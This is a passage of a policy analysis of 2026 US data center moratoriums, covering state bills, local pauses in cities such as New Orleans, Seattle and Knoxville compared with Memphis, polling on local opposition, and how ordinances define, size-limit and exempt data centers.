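States have done much less than cities and counties. In March 2026, MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, found 14 moratorium bills in 11 states, none of which had passed a chamber. By 1 July, lawmakers in 15 states were considering a pause or ban, according to Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?*, which cites the National Conference of State Legislatures. Tyndall and colleagues report that only Maine and New York had sent a bill to the governor.

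Maine nearly adopted the first statewide moratorium. Its legislature passed LD 307 on 14 April (Stateside, *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria*, 2026). The bill would have paused data centers of 20 MW or more for about 18 months (Commercial Property Executive, *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*).

Governor Janet Mills vetoed it ten days later. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that Mills did not oppose a moratorium as such but wanted an exemption for a $550 million project in Jay, a former mill town that she said "needs those jobs". The project was supposed to bring more than 800 construction jobs and 100 permanent ones.

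The company behind the project pulled out despite the veto, according to The Real News Network, and Maine towns began working on their own pauses. Warren scheduled a special town meeting for 8 July to vote on one. Wiscasset officials proposed a 180-day pause for the November ballot, even though the developer of a $5 billion data center there had already abandoned its plans. A single exemption in the state bill might have avoided much of this and given Maine one set of dates instead of a different one in every town.

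On 14 July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order pausing state environmental permits for data centers for up to a year. The order's 50 MW threshold exempts traditional data centers. The legislature's separate bill would have set the threshold at 20 MW, which would have covered the larger traditional data centers. Local pauses often have even lower thresholds. Broomfield's is 10 MW, and the rejected Memphis ordinance had none.

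Hochul's order also does not change local zoning. A company that wants to build a 30 MW data center in New York still needs the town's approval, and the town can adopt its own moratorium.

Sources differ on whether to count Texas alongside New York as a state with a data center pause. Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) counted statewide blocks in both states in early September. Adhikari, writing six days later, counted only New York. According to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), Texas halted new grid connections for data centers pending an audit involving ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid. That halt could stop a project as effectively as a zoning moratorium, but it is a different kind of measure, and most local trackers would not include it.

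In June, Arizona's governor signed a three-year moratorium on new sales tax breaks for data centers, which makes building them there more expensive but does not prohibit it.

Heatmap considered New Hampshire the state most likely to pause data centers next. Its Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, planned to put a moratorium in the next budget. New Hampshire has almost no data centers, so a pause there would carry little political risk and affect very little construction. A pause in Arizona, where the attorney general called for a statewide one at the end of August, would carry more political risk and affect much more construction.

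The furthest-reaching proposal is the federal AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. It would immediately pause construction of new AI data centers nationwide. The pause would have no fixed length and would last until Congress passed laws to protect workers, consumers and the environment. That could take many years, since Congress has not yet passed any data center legislation. A city council would have trouble calling its own pause temporary if it depended on such an uncertain event.

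A national pause would have kept SpaceXAI from starting new buildings in either Memphis or Southaven, which Memphis could not do alone. Developers would have to build abroad or wait. Critics argue that broad moratoriums would therefore concede ground to China, an objection that hardly applies to a pause in one city. Davis Wright Tremaine cites Epoch AI data that put the United States' share of the world's computing performance in GPU clusters at about 74.5%, against 14.1% for China. The firm says the bill is widely viewed as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

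## What sets off a local pause?

A local pause usually starts when people learn that a company wants to build a particular data center nearby, often before the company has applied for a permit. *New York Moratoria* (2026), the New York portion of Bommarito's data, lists what prompted five town proposals, and four involved a named project. The sample is tiny, but New Orleans and Lysander, New York, also fit the pattern. Seattle reacted to several companies at once, and Knoxville acted with no known project. Memphis is harder to classify because two large data centers were already running there.

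### New Orleans

In December 2025, MS Solar Grid Data held a neighborhood meeting about a data center it wanted to build in New Orleans East. The site was in a single-family residential district, where developers must hold such a meeting before applying to rezone. The company had not yet applied when the city council voted on 28 January 2026 to ban data centers for a year. Mayor Helena Moreno said she had learned of the project only through the news, according to WTOP's *New Orleans City Council bans data centers for a year*.

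The New Orleans City Council passed two motions, according to its news release (New Orleans City Council, 2026). One told the City Planning Commission to study how the zoning code should define data centers and where it should allow them. The other began a one-year "interim zoning district", which halts licenses and approvals for data centers across the city. Council members mentioned electricity bills and water. Lesli Harris added that companies often put data centers in Black and Brown communities. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton raised the same objection in Memphis.

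The council could have stopped this project without a pause by refusing the rezoning. Its president, JP Morrell, was more worried about the missing definition. "When you don't define an item, you create loopholes for it to exist," he said. A local television station had reported a description of the project as a "prefabricated office building for computers", according to Axios' *New Orleans City Council moves toward data center ban*. A developer with land already zoned for offices could try the same description and perhaps avoid a council vote.

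Some opponents of the data center also opposed the pause. Osarumwense Adun told the council that writing data centers into the code would make it possible to build one after the one-year pause. That could happen, but leaving them out of the code doesn't ban them either. Aurora, Illinois, for example, had approved them as warehouses.

### Lysander

A local developer wants to build a 300 MW data center on 120 acres in Lysander, a town near Syracuse. On 16 April 2026, residents told the town board it was moving too slowly and asked for a moratorium. The board instructed its attorney that night to draft one. The county and town planning boards received the draft for review, according to the Town of Lysander's *Data Center Moratorium Updates* (2026). On 7 May, the town board voted 4-0 to adopt a six-month pause.

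More than 350 residents attended that meeting, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research group in New York. More than 1,800 people had signed a petition against the project, according to *Lysander Town Board voting tonight on temporary data center moratorium* (Willis, 2026), a report for the radio station WAER. The town supervisor, Kevin Rode, asked speakers to discuss only the moratorium and not the merits of data centers. That must have frustrated people who had come because of one data center, but it probably helps the town if the developer ever argues that the pause targeted a single project.

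The six-month pause may not have delayed the developer much, because the company had not asked to build yet and was waiting to hear whether it could connect to the grid. Rode thought six months would be enough time to draft regulations, and said the board could extend the pause if it wasn't.

When residents also asked about a ban, officials replied on 16 April that an owner could challenge one in court, particularly an owner already pursuing a project (Town of Lysander, 2026). In June, a town committee heard Saline Township, Michigan, described as a warning. According to *Lysander Data Center Advisory Committee Meeting* (Town of Lysander, 2026), the township refused to rezone land for a data center on 10 September 2025, the owner sued two days later, and the board voted to settle on 1 October. Construction began the following June.

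### Other named projects in New York

Hundreds of people attended a meeting on 3 June in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, about a $2 billion, 300 MW data center that a developer planned for a former coke plant. Their concerns included pollution, noise, utility bills and property values. One speaker compared the site to Love Canal, a neighborhood in the same region built near buried toxic waste. About two months later, on 3 August, the town board unanimously approved a one-year moratorium, according to WKBW's *Town of Tonawanda approves one-year moratorium on data centers* (2026). On Long Island, Brookhaven adopted an 18-month pause in July as opposition to a 176.6 MW proposal grew, according to MacGowan's *Brookhaven Town OKs 18-month AI data center moratorium* (2026).

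Lansing had the same trigger but decided not to pause. In 2025 it considered a one-year moratorium, partly because TeraWulf planned a data center at a former coal plant, but then withdrew the proposal. Its zoning board of appeals later decided that the existing code allowed the project. On 18 November 2026, the town board voted 3-2 to prohibit data centers. The measure may have needed four votes because of a protest by landowners, according to *Lansing votes 3–2 for data center ban* (2026), a report on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. If Lansing had paused in 2025, it could have written the new law before the appeals board ruled on the project.

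Massena, in the far north of the state, had a proposal for a 635 MW complex before its planning board. Residents lobbied for months for a six-month pause, but the town board voted it down, according to North Country Now's *Massena town board split on future of data centers in North Country* (2026).

### Seattle

In April 2026, news reports said four companies had approached Seattle City Light, the city-owned electric utility, about building five large data centers. The data centers could have drawn up to 369 MW in total, enough for about 300,000 homes. None of the companies had formally requested service or committed to building, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Seattle Considers 365-Day Data Center Moratorium*.

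Residents responded with thousands of emails, according to Seattle City Council's *Councilmembers introducing moratorium on data centers in Seattle*. By the time of the vote, the bill's main sponsor, Eddie Lin, said the council had heard from "tens of thousands of residents". The growth may be smaller than it looks, because the first number counts emails and the second counts people, and Lin had a bill to promote. The council unanimously passed a one-year moratorium on 9 June, six to ten weeks after the April reports. Charlotte, a larger city, had adopted one the day before, although TechRadar's *'It doesn't benefit us'* (2026) calls Seattle the largest American city to have done so.

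Five requests at once give a city a stronger reason to pause than a single project of their average size, about 74 MW. If the city reviews each project separately, it may find that the grid can supply any one of them and never check whether it can supply all five. Seattle already had about 30 small data centers, which had not caused a similar reaction.

Lin objected mainly to the cost to residents, who he said "should not be subsidizing record profits of large corporations". Seattle can address this because it owns its utility, and the council was already expecting legislation to set a separate rate for very large customers. Memphis also owns its utility, but xAI had brought in gas turbines to make up for the shortage of grid power.

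Similarly, developers were proposing many projects in the Tulsa, Oklahoma, region when the city's council unanimously adopted a nine-month pause in March. The sponsor had wanted a year, according to OK Energy Today's *Tulsa adopts moratorium on new data centers* (2026).

### Knoxville

The city council in Knoxville, Tennessee, voted for a pause when no data center proposals were pending. City of Knoxville's *City Council Approves North Waterfront Plan, Data Center Moratorium* (2026) confirms this and calls the measure "a proactive step." As in New Orleans, the zoning code did not define a data center.

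On 8 June, Knoxville Mayor Indya Kincannon wrote to the city-county planning office, asking it to research rules for where data centers could go and how they should operate. In the letter, which the city published in *Mayor Seeks Unified Approach on Data Centers* (2026), she also said she would ask the council for a one-year pause later in the summer. The council approved an emergency ordinance on 7 July that halts permits and construction for large data centers until 7 July 2027, or until the city adopts regulations. WIVK's *Knoxville Approves One-Year Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026) lists city leaders' reasons, including demand for power and water, effects on neighbors, the city's greenhouse gas goals and the small number of jobs.

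Other local governments probably influenced Knoxville's timing. Knox County, which surrounds the city, had asked the same planners for recommendations and adopted its own one-year pause in June by a 10-0 vote. Loudon, Anderson and Morgan counties, also in East Tennessee, had pauses lasting six months to two years. With so many neighbors closed to data centers, Knoxville had reason to expect developers to come there next. Blount County, in the same region, instead wrote regulations without pausing first.

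Knoxville had a large advantage over Memphis. No developer there had filed a plan that Tennessee's vesting law might protect, so the pause could cover every future large project.

*Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes such early measures as a new phase in data center politics. In June, Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused construction for 18 months. In August, Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because of its limited water supply, although it had no specific proposal. But two of the briefing's other examples were reactions to nearby projects. Superior, Wisconsin, acted after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in the next town, across the Minnesota line, and Harpersville, Alabama, acted after developers approached its neighbors. The briefing's publisher also sells reports on opposition to data centers, so it benefits if developers believe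 the risk is widespread.

### Did Memphis act unusually late?

The table compares the main cases. Start dates are approximate where the trigger was a news report or a public meeting.

| Place | Trigger | Main stated concerns | Time from trigger to vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | One proposed data center; no zoning definition | Power bills, water, siting in Black and Brown communities | Four to eight weeks | One-year pause |
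| Lysander | A proposed 300 MW campus | Environment, noise, energy, traffic | Three weeks from residents' request | Six-month pause, 4-0 |
| Seattle | Five possible projects, 369 MW in all | Utility rates, water, pollution | Six to ten weeks | One-year pause, unanimous |
| Knoxville | None pending; the mayor's letter | Power, water, neighborhoods, few jobs | 29 days | One-year pause |
| Memphis | News of a fourth SpaceXAI data center | Lack of notice and rules, noise, environment | About 12 weeks to the final vote | Long pause failed 6-6; 135-day pause passed |

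The Memphis council held its first vote less than three weeks after Musk's post in late July, as fast as Lysander. But that post came two years after Colossus 1 opened. By then, Memphis had far more computing power running than the other cities were worried about getting. The computers at Colossus 2 alone could draw more than twice as much power as the five projects that alarmed Seattle.

Other places already had data centers operating when they adopted pauses. North Tonawanda, a separate city from the Town of Tonawanda, probably had the reasons closest to Memphis's, because people in both places had experienced one facility before they objected to the next. North Tonawanda residents had complained for years about noise from a bitcoin mine, which is also a building full of computers, and then learned of a plan to convert it for AI. In June 2026, the council unanimously extended its existing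 moratorium for another year, according to The Energy Mag's *North Tonawanda Extends Data Center Pause as AI Conversion Plan Faces Pushback* (2026).

The pause in Orangetown, north of New York City, works more like the one proposed in Memphis. The town already had a data center, in the hamlet of Orangeburg, and residents had been protesting plans to expand capacity there, according to WAMC's *Data center regs advance as opposition to Albany site grows* (2026). The town board adopted a moratorium in August, but *Hudson Valley residents dissatisfied with data center moratorium* (Guerra, 2026) reports that it does not apply to the project they were protesting, a second data center that DataBank already had before the planning board. Minihard would probably have been exempt from the Memphis ordinance in much the same way.

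Cleveland's three-month pause covers new stand-alone data centers and expansions of existing ones, according to the City of Cleveland (2026). The Knoxville area also had three data centers, but they used much less power than the large ones elsewhere in the country.

It isn't unusual for a city to act after it already has a data center. The size of what Memphis had is unusual, but there is little to compare it with because very few cities in the world have anything like Colossus 2. Most places have no large data center, so most pauses would come before the first one even if having one made a council more likely to act.

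Some experienced places, such as Loudoun County, Virginia, also change their rules without a pause, so a list of pauses would miss them.

### What Americans think about local data centers

Gallup first asked about local data centers in a survey on 2–18 March 2026. Its report, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, found that 71% of Americans opposed building them locally, including 48% who were strongly opposed. About a quarter were in favor. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

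Opposition was 75% in the South, higher than in the East or the West. Majorities of both parties were opposed, but Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be strongly opposed (56% to 39%).

A survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center at almost the same time found much less opposition. In February and March, 49% were opposed. By June and July, opposition had risen to 61%, according to the center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

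Most of the gap between the two surveys probably comes from the answers they offered. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter of them did so in the summer. Gallup's figures leave little room for a middle group. Among people in the Annenberg survey who took a side, about 70% were opposed in the spring, very close to Gallup's 71%, and 81% were opposed in the summer. Opposition does seem to have grown, and Gallup might well find a higher figure if it asked again.

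Opinions about AI hardly changed over those months. In Annenberg's summer survey, 60% of heavy AI users opposed a local data center, compared with 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month. These local fights are not mainly about AI, although some of Gallup's respondents did give AI as their reason.

National polls help explain how councils vote more than when they vote. With opposition this broad, a council member has little to lose by supporting a pause. Memphis's vote was tied, but the votes in Lysander, Tonawanda, Tulsa, Seattle and Knox County were all unanimous apart from absences and a recusal. However, a majority of residents probably opposed data centers in hundreds of towns that didn't pause them, and New Orleans acted before either survey began. People also have to hear about a project, or expect one, before they ask their council to stop it.

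### Power, water, noise and secrecy

In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centers to explain their opposition in their own words. Half mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned effects on local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share gave economic reasons, including higher utility bills.

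Elected officials talk about electricity prices more than survey answers would suggest. In Gallup's March survey, 73% of people who worried about the supply and cost of energy opposed a local data center, but so did 65% of those who didn't worry. The difference was much larger for the environment. Among people who worried about its quality, 78% were opposed, against 52% of those who didn't. Electricity bills may still be a good argument for politicians, because every household gets one, including those that care little about the environment. A zoning pause cannot do much about electricity prices in a city that has no control over rates.

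Lysander also had the least left to decide on the two water issues its committee cared about most. Members scored their water concerns, apparently with 3 as the highest priority. Wastewater and who pays for new pipes both got 3.0, while water use got 2.7 and groundwater levels 1.8, according to the Town of Lysander's *Lysander Data Center Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) for 31 July. The county handles the town's wastewater, and the planning board already makes developers pay for pipes in most cases. The town can still put conditions on a project, and the committee's work shows residents which office to ask.

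Elsewhere, concern about water or power has been enough to prompt a pause. Sultana and Ahmed (2026) describe in *Beyond PUE* how Champaign County, Illinois, adopted a one-year moratorium in April after residents worried about projected demand for both. They argue that the industry's standard measure of efficiency, which compares a building's total electricity use with what its computers need, does not show how much a data center strains local supplies. A data center can score well on it and still draw drinking water from a depleted aquifer. Better disclosure would let a council test such concerns before it votes. In New Orleans, the company had not filed plans showing how much water it wanted.

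Noise ranks low in national polls, probably because most people have never lived near a data center. But it was a major complaint in North Tonawanda and Southaven, where residents could already hear the machines.

Gallup's published reasons do not include secrecy, but its question was about data centers, not how companies get them approved. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, placed 34.2% of the posts opposing data centers under the theme "community resistance and secrecy". That theme also includes disputes over approvals and strain on the grid, so the figure overstates secrecy, and some of the posts are about Canada. *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026) found that the main community concerns in Georgia included the scale of data centers, who benefits from them, and a lack of transparency about where they would go.

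Secrecy has also affected local officials. The mayor of New Orleans and the Memphis council learned of projects secondhand, and a Southaven alderman had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Lysander residents asked whether their town might sign one too, and Rode said state law did not allow it. Developers have also accused officials of secrecy. One that is suing Chatham County, North Carolina, alleges that the county's moratorium came out of "closed-door" discussions among officials, according to WilmerHale.

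Secrecy probably explains the timing of many pauses better than water or electricity does. Worries about resources are much the same from month to month, but when a company has kept a project quiet, the public learns of it all at once, and the council has to respond before the developer files. A city could reduce that pressure without a pause by requiring staff to tell the council whenever someone files plans for a large data center. In Memphis, such a rule would have given council members almost five months' notice of Minihard.

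## What do other pauses cover, and what do they exempt?

Other cities' pauses were often narrower than the one Memphis rejected. Savannah, Georgia, paused only large data centers and warehouse conversions. Tulsa, Oklahoma, exempted the project residents had been protesting. Small differences in wording can also determine whether a company may expand a data center it already runs. This was the main uncertainty about SpaceXAI in Memphis.

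| Place | Adopted? | What the measure covers | What the city stops | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, long pause | No, failed 6-6 | Data centers of any size | Accepting, processing, approving and issuing zoning, land use and building permits | None reported |
| Savannah, Georgia | Yes, 155-day ordinance | 10 MW or more, plus conversions of warehouses of 200,000 square feet or more | Accepting, processing and approving applications | Permit holders who have already spent heavily; some signed conversion contracts |
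| Little Rock, Arkansas | No, 18-month draft | Hyperscale data centers only | Approving and issuing permits | Existing facilities that do not become hyperscale; schools, hospitals and farms; vested projects |
| Tulsa, Oklahoma | Yes, nine-month ordinance | "Data Center use", with no size in the title | Accepting, processing and issuing building permits | First two phases of Project Anthem |
| Cleveland, Ohio | Yes, three months | New stand-alone data centers and expansions | As proposed: zoning permits, certificates of occupancy, utility permits | Data centers that share a building with other uses |
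| Johnson City, Tennessee | Yes, one-year resolution | New data centers, including bitcoin mines, in the heavy industrial district | Land use applications and building permits | None reported |

### Which texts the cities adopted

Savannah's council unanimously adopted its pause on 27 August 2026, The Current GA (2026) reported. The reported length and thresholds match the full text the city attached to its agenda. If the mayor signed the ordinance the same day, it expires on 29 January 2027. The council may extend it once, by up to 60 days.

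Little Rock still had no pause after months of trying, Arkansas Advocate's *Outside of Little Rock, Arkansas counties and cities move ahead* (2026) reported on 12 August. The city had passed permanent regulations in June instead. The City of Little Rock's 18-month draft, *Temporary Hyperscale Data Center Moratorium & Public Review Ordinance*, has the words "PASSED: August 4, 2026" printed above blank signature lines, but the date seems to be part of the template. A shorter rival draft has the same line, and the City of Little Rock's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) agenda lists that draft as withdrawn.

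The City of Tulsa's (2026) agenda title describes a 365-day moratorium, but the council shortened the pause and widened the exemption for Project Anthem before the vote on 25 March. According to Morgan's *Tulsa City Council votes to approve moratorium on data center construction*, the pause ends on 31 December, or earlier if the city changes its zoning code.

Cleveland's moratorium also changed, ending up at three months. In May, the planning commission had accepted amendments that would have let it run for up to a year, according to NEOtrans' *Cleveland’s proposed Data Center moratorium in a race against time, technology*.

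### What counts as a data center

Every definition has to distinguish a data center from an office with a server room. Savannah's covers a facility "whose primary purpose" is housing computer systems, and Little Rock's draft covers one "used primarily" for handling digital data. Both depend on how a building is used, so they avoid the doubt about converted buildings left by Memphis's phrase "primarily designed." Garden City, Georgia, explicitly exempts server rooms that are incidental to a business, school or government building from its six-month pause, according to Curl in *Garden City imposes data center moratorium*.

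Cleveland exempts more than that, because its pause covers only stand-alone data centers and so leaves out some real ones. An old office building in the city's theater district has several floors of servers and the headquarters of BlueBridge Networks, the company that runs them. More servers on another floor would presumably not count as a stand-alone data center. The exemption makes sense if the concern is large new campuses, but it also gives developers a reason to put offices in a data center and call the building mixed-use, though a small amount of office space shouldn't be enough to qualify.

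A moratorium that refers only to buildings may not cover equipment outside them. In April, H5 Data Centers applied to add generators to its 351,000-square-foot data center in downtown Cleveland, on the site of five storefronts it planned to demolish. Shannan Leonard, the city's chief zoning administrator, asked for the moratorium to refer to a "facility and building". "Data centers aren't just buildings, as defined in our code," she told the planning commission. Without that change, H5 could have argued that the generator yard was not a data center.

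Memphis's definition listed backup generators but did not make clear whether it covered gas turbines that run all day. Little Rock's measure was clearer. It exempted power generation unless its main purpose was to support a hyperscale data center, so a private gas plant like SpaceXAI's would not have been exempt. The same rule applied to water and wastewater facilities, so a project like the unfinished recycling plant in Memphis would have had trouble qualifying for the exemption.

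Johnson City's moratorium included bitcoin mines, according to SuperTalk 92.9's *One year moratorium in Johnson City for data centers*. A bitcoin mine may employ even fewer people than other data centers and makes similar noise. Its owner can also replace the machines with AI servers later, as the owner of a mine in North Tonawanda, New York, planned to do. If a pause exempted mines, a developer could get a permit for one during the pause and convert it afterward. Memphis's definition would also have covered mines, since it applied to any electronic system that processes digital information.

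Johnson City's pause applies only in its I-2 district, which is for heavy industry. Right after adopting the pause, the commission voted to limit data centers to I-2. Together, the pause and the zoning block new data centers throughout the city for a year. When the pause ends, data centers will be allowed again, but only in I-2.

Johnson City's pause may not cover data centers built inside existing buildings. SuperTalk 92.9 describes the paused building permits as permits for "new construction". xAI's first two Memphis data centers went into an existing factory and an existing warehouse, and a company doing the same in Johnson City could argue that it was not constructing anything new.

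Savannah's ordinance notes growing interest from developers in converting warehouses. It bars turning any warehouse or industrial building of 200,000 square feet or more, even an empty one, into a data center, "regardless of the Electrical Capacity". The million-square-foot warehouse that became Colossus 2 would have fallen under this rule even if xAI had planned to install only a few racks of servers.

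However, the same ordinance exempts any data center below 10 MW. If an owner wanted to put a 5 MW data center in a 300,000-square-foot warehouse, the conversion rule would forbid it and the exemption would allow it. The city would probably have the better argument if it blocked the project, because the conversion rule is more specific and would add almost nothing if it covered only data centers that the 10 MW threshold already stopped. One more clause in the list of exemptions would have resolved the conflict.

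### Where to set the threshold

A pause with a threshold allows small data centers that Memphis's long pause would have delayed. Savannah had already accepted a permit for a data center of less than 25,000 square feet, and another was pending. Both projects can go ahead if they are below 10 MW and not in a large converted warehouse.

The drawback of a size threshold is that developers will design projects just below it. Little Rock's draft would have applied above 75 MW. The five projects that alarmed Seattle averaged about 74 MW each, so a typical one could have been exempt under it if it fit in a single building of moderate size.

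A 10 MW threshold like Savannah's might have exempted the one project that worried the small town of Pawhuska, Oklahoma. *Oklahoma Moratoria* (2026), the Oklahoma portion of Bommarito's data, describes a proposal to turn an abandoned warehouse near an elementary school there into an AI data center of 8 to 10 MW. The city responded by pausing every action that would advance data center development.

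Cities also disagree on what to measure. Floor area is easy to check on a plan, but the electrical load that fits in a given area varies widely. Mattoon, Illinois, used 21,780 square feet, or half an acre. The City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) describes that as small compared with many hyperscale projects. In August, Tulsa was considering a definition based on square footage, according to the Tulsa Flyer (2026).

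One way to compare the thresholds is to use the density of a real proposal. In May, Lakeland Equity Group was planning a 150 MW data center in Cleveland with 300,000 square feet of floor space, or 500 watts per square foot. At that density, Mattoon's limit works out to about 11 MW, very close to Savannah's. Little Rock's floor-area limit of 250,000 square feet would allow 125 MW, so its 75 MW limit would usually apply first. Savannah's small data center could draw as much as 12.5 MW and be over the line. (It probably draws much less, because older kinds of data center are far less dense.)

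Developers can also split a project. To prevent this, Savannah adds together the loads of data centers that are within 1,000 feet of each other, share infrastructure such as a substation, or have a common owner. A 25% stake is enough to count as common ownership. The city manager decides in writing whether several projects count as one, and a developer can appeal to the council.

These rules may cover too many projects. Meeting any one of the three tests is enough, so a company planning a 4 MW data center next door to somebody else's 7 MW data center would have to wait, although neither is large. Read literally, the ordinance would also count two 6 MW data centers on opposite sides of the city together if one company owned both.

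Little Rock's draft uses a rule that is simpler than Savannah's but much easier to get around. A data center with more than one principal building on a single parcel would count as hyperscale, even if each building were the size of a house. A developer with two neighboring parcels could put a 70 MW building on each and stay outside the definition.

### Which permits the city withholds

Savannah's ordinance stops staff from accepting, processing or approving applications, including those for rezonings, variances, building permits and site plans. Little Rock's draft lists similar permits but only bars the city from approving or issuing them. Staff could presumably have kept taking applications during the 18-month pause, although the draft's definition of "moratorium" also mentions processing and review. A developer who expected the pause to end would have wanted to file early to be first in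 line.

The title of Tulsa's pause mentions only building permits, so a landowner there could seek a rezoning in the meantime and be ready to apply for a building permit on 1 January. Oklahoma City adopted its own pause four weeks later, and a memo by its city manager describes a halt on new rezoning requests as well as permits (Freeman, 2026). Tulsa's version is easier on developers, but its council risks approving sites before its planners have decided where data centers belong.

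Cleveland's proposal extended further into the development process than the others. It covered certificates of occupancy, without which a finished building can't open, and permits from the city's Department of Public Utilities. Freezing utility permits could stop a company from adding power or water service to a building it already occupies. Withholding a certificate of occupancy is harsher, because the developer may already have paid for the entire building.

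Mattoon's moratorium also applies up to 1.5 miles beyond the city limits, where Illinois gives the city zoning authority. A developer cannot avoid it by buying land just outside the city, as one perhaps could have in Memphis.

### Which projects can continue

Developers who have already spent money on a project are the most likely to sue over a pause. Exempting their projects lowers the legal risk, but those projects are often the ones that made people ask for a pause.

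Tulsa's pause followed a community backlash against Project Anthem, a $1 billion data center that Meta is developing on 340 acres in the east of the city. KJRH, a local television station, reported in *Tulsa city councilors pump brakes on new centers for 2026* (2026) that the council added the project's second phase to an exemption that already covered the first. The pause also did not affect Project Clydesdale, another data center that builders had already started. Morgan described Anthem as the only major project in the pipeline in Tulsa County. The pause therefore mostly protected the protesters from a third phase of Anthem and from companies that had not arrived yet.

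Even with the exemption, Meta's second phase still needed a zoning decision, and city staff had recommended denial, according to the Tulsa Flyer (2026). The planning commission was due to decide a week after the council's vote. A city keeps more control when it exempts a project that needs discretionary approval than when it exempts one that can be built by right, because it can still refuse the first.

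Little Rock's withdrawn draft was a similar compromise. The City of Little Rock's *An Ordinance to Amend Little Rock, Ark., Ordinance No. 22,784* (2026) would have refused hyperscale applications until 1 January 2027, except for a 300,000-square-foot project by Willowbend Capital, for which the city had signed a memorandum of understanding in 2025. The 18-month draft exempted no project by name, so Willowbend would have had to prove that it had a final permit or land use approval and had made substantial investments or commitments in reliance on it. Under that draft, buying land and paying lawyers generally would not count. A memorandum of understanding probably would not have been enough either, so the board's choice of draft mattered a great deal to Willowbend.

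In surrounding Pulaski County, the legislature voted in May to exempt an AVAIO project, which had prompted much of the opposition, from a proposed one-year pause. The exemption got eight votes, the minimum needed, according to States Newsroom's *Arkansas most populous county approves data center moratorium exemption*. The pause itself failed, so the exemption was no longer needed. The States Newsroom article had reported that the pause passed with ten votes, a mistake for which the county clerk apologized (UALR Public Radio, 2026).

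Savannah is much stricter about projects already under way. A developer can continue only if they had a building permit before the pause began and have spent substantial sums relying on it. A permit holder who has neither started work nor ordered custom materials will probably have to stop. Pending applications wait until the pause ends but keep their original filing dates. The ordinance doesn't specify whether the old or new rules will then apply to them.

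Under one generous exception, the owner of an occupied warehouse can continue a conversion without any permit after signing a binding contract for it and spending heavily in reliance on that contract. The city may not have known about such contracts when it voted. This happened with wind power in Independence County, Arkansas, which banned turbines for three years in October 2025 and then learned that a company already had dozens of contracts to build them. A county official told the Arkansas Advocate that the experience "absolutely" contributed to the county's decision to pause data centers before anyone proposed one.

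Savannah reduced the danger by requiring anyone claiming a vested right to file within 30 days of the pause taking effect or lose the claim under the ordinance. By late September, the city should have had a complete list of the projects that might continue. Other cities could easily copy this deadline, which would be useful even to a council that wanted to exempt every project on the list.

A developer without a vested right can ask Savannah's city manager for an exception, but few will qualify. The applicant must have binding, financially secured commitments to offset the project's effects on water, power and roads. It must also show, by clear and convincing evidence, that waiting would deprive the land of all economically viable use, which is hard to prove because almost any industrial lot can be used for something else for 155 days. The exception seems to serve more to protect the city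 against a lawsuit than to let good projects proceed.

### A 150 MW addition

Suppose a company runs a 40 MW data center in one building on industrial land it owns. After a pause begins, it applies for a building permit for a second building on the same parcel. The new building would draw another 150 MW from the grid. The company has no earlier permit or application for the second building.

The table treats all four texts as if they were in force, although Memphis and Little Rock never adopted theirs.

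| Text | Does it stop the addition? | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis, long pause | Probably | "building" or "campus" |
| Savannah | Yes | "new Large-Scale Data Center" |
| Little Rock, 18-month draft | Yes | "expansion of hyperscale data centers" |
| Tulsa | Yes, unless it belongs to Anthem's first two phases | "construction on, or use of, property" |

The answer is least certain for Memphis because the definition, as the Memphis Flyer published it, treats both a single building and a whole campus as a data center. The same wording makes it unclear how the pause would apply to another SpaceXAI building beside Colossus 2. The other three texts leave the company less room to argue.

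In Savannah, the new building is itself a data center of more than 10 MW, so the pause clearly applies. The company would have a better argument if it attached the addition to its existing building. The ordinance covers the expansion of an existing facility "to Large-Scale Data Center capacity", and a 40 MW facility already has that capacity. On a literal reading, the city could stop a 9 MW data center from growing to 11 MW but not a 40 MW one from growing to 190 MW. The council can't have intended that. None of the ordinance's exemptions for existing data centers clearly covers one that is already above 10 MW and wants to grow, which suggests that the pause was meant to apply to it, though "to or beyond" would have been clearer.

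Asking for an exception would not help either, because the company already runs a data center on the parcel and can hardly claim that the land has no viable use.

Little Rock's draft explicitly addresses expansions, which leaves little room for dispute over whether they are covered. It exempts expansions of existing commercial and industrial facilities unless the work converts them into hyperscale data centers. Going from 40 MW to 190 MW would do that. Adding the second building would too, regardless of the site's electrical load.

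The draft's weak point is that it counts only "grid power", so the 75 MW limit might not apply if the company ran the new building on its own gas turbines. The company would also have to put the building on a separate parcel and keep it under 250,000 square feet, which means packing in the computers more tightly than Lakeland planned to in Cleveland. This is plausible, since SpaceXAI has used both turbines and neighboring plots for Colossus 2, though Minihard, at 312,000 square feet, would have been too big.

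Tulsa's wording is the simplest and works well here. It covers the company's project because the company needs a building permit to construct something on property for data center use, whether the result is a new data center, an expansion or part of a campus. The exemption for Anthem matters more than the wording. If the company were Meta and the addition were Anthem's second phase, the pause would not stop it.

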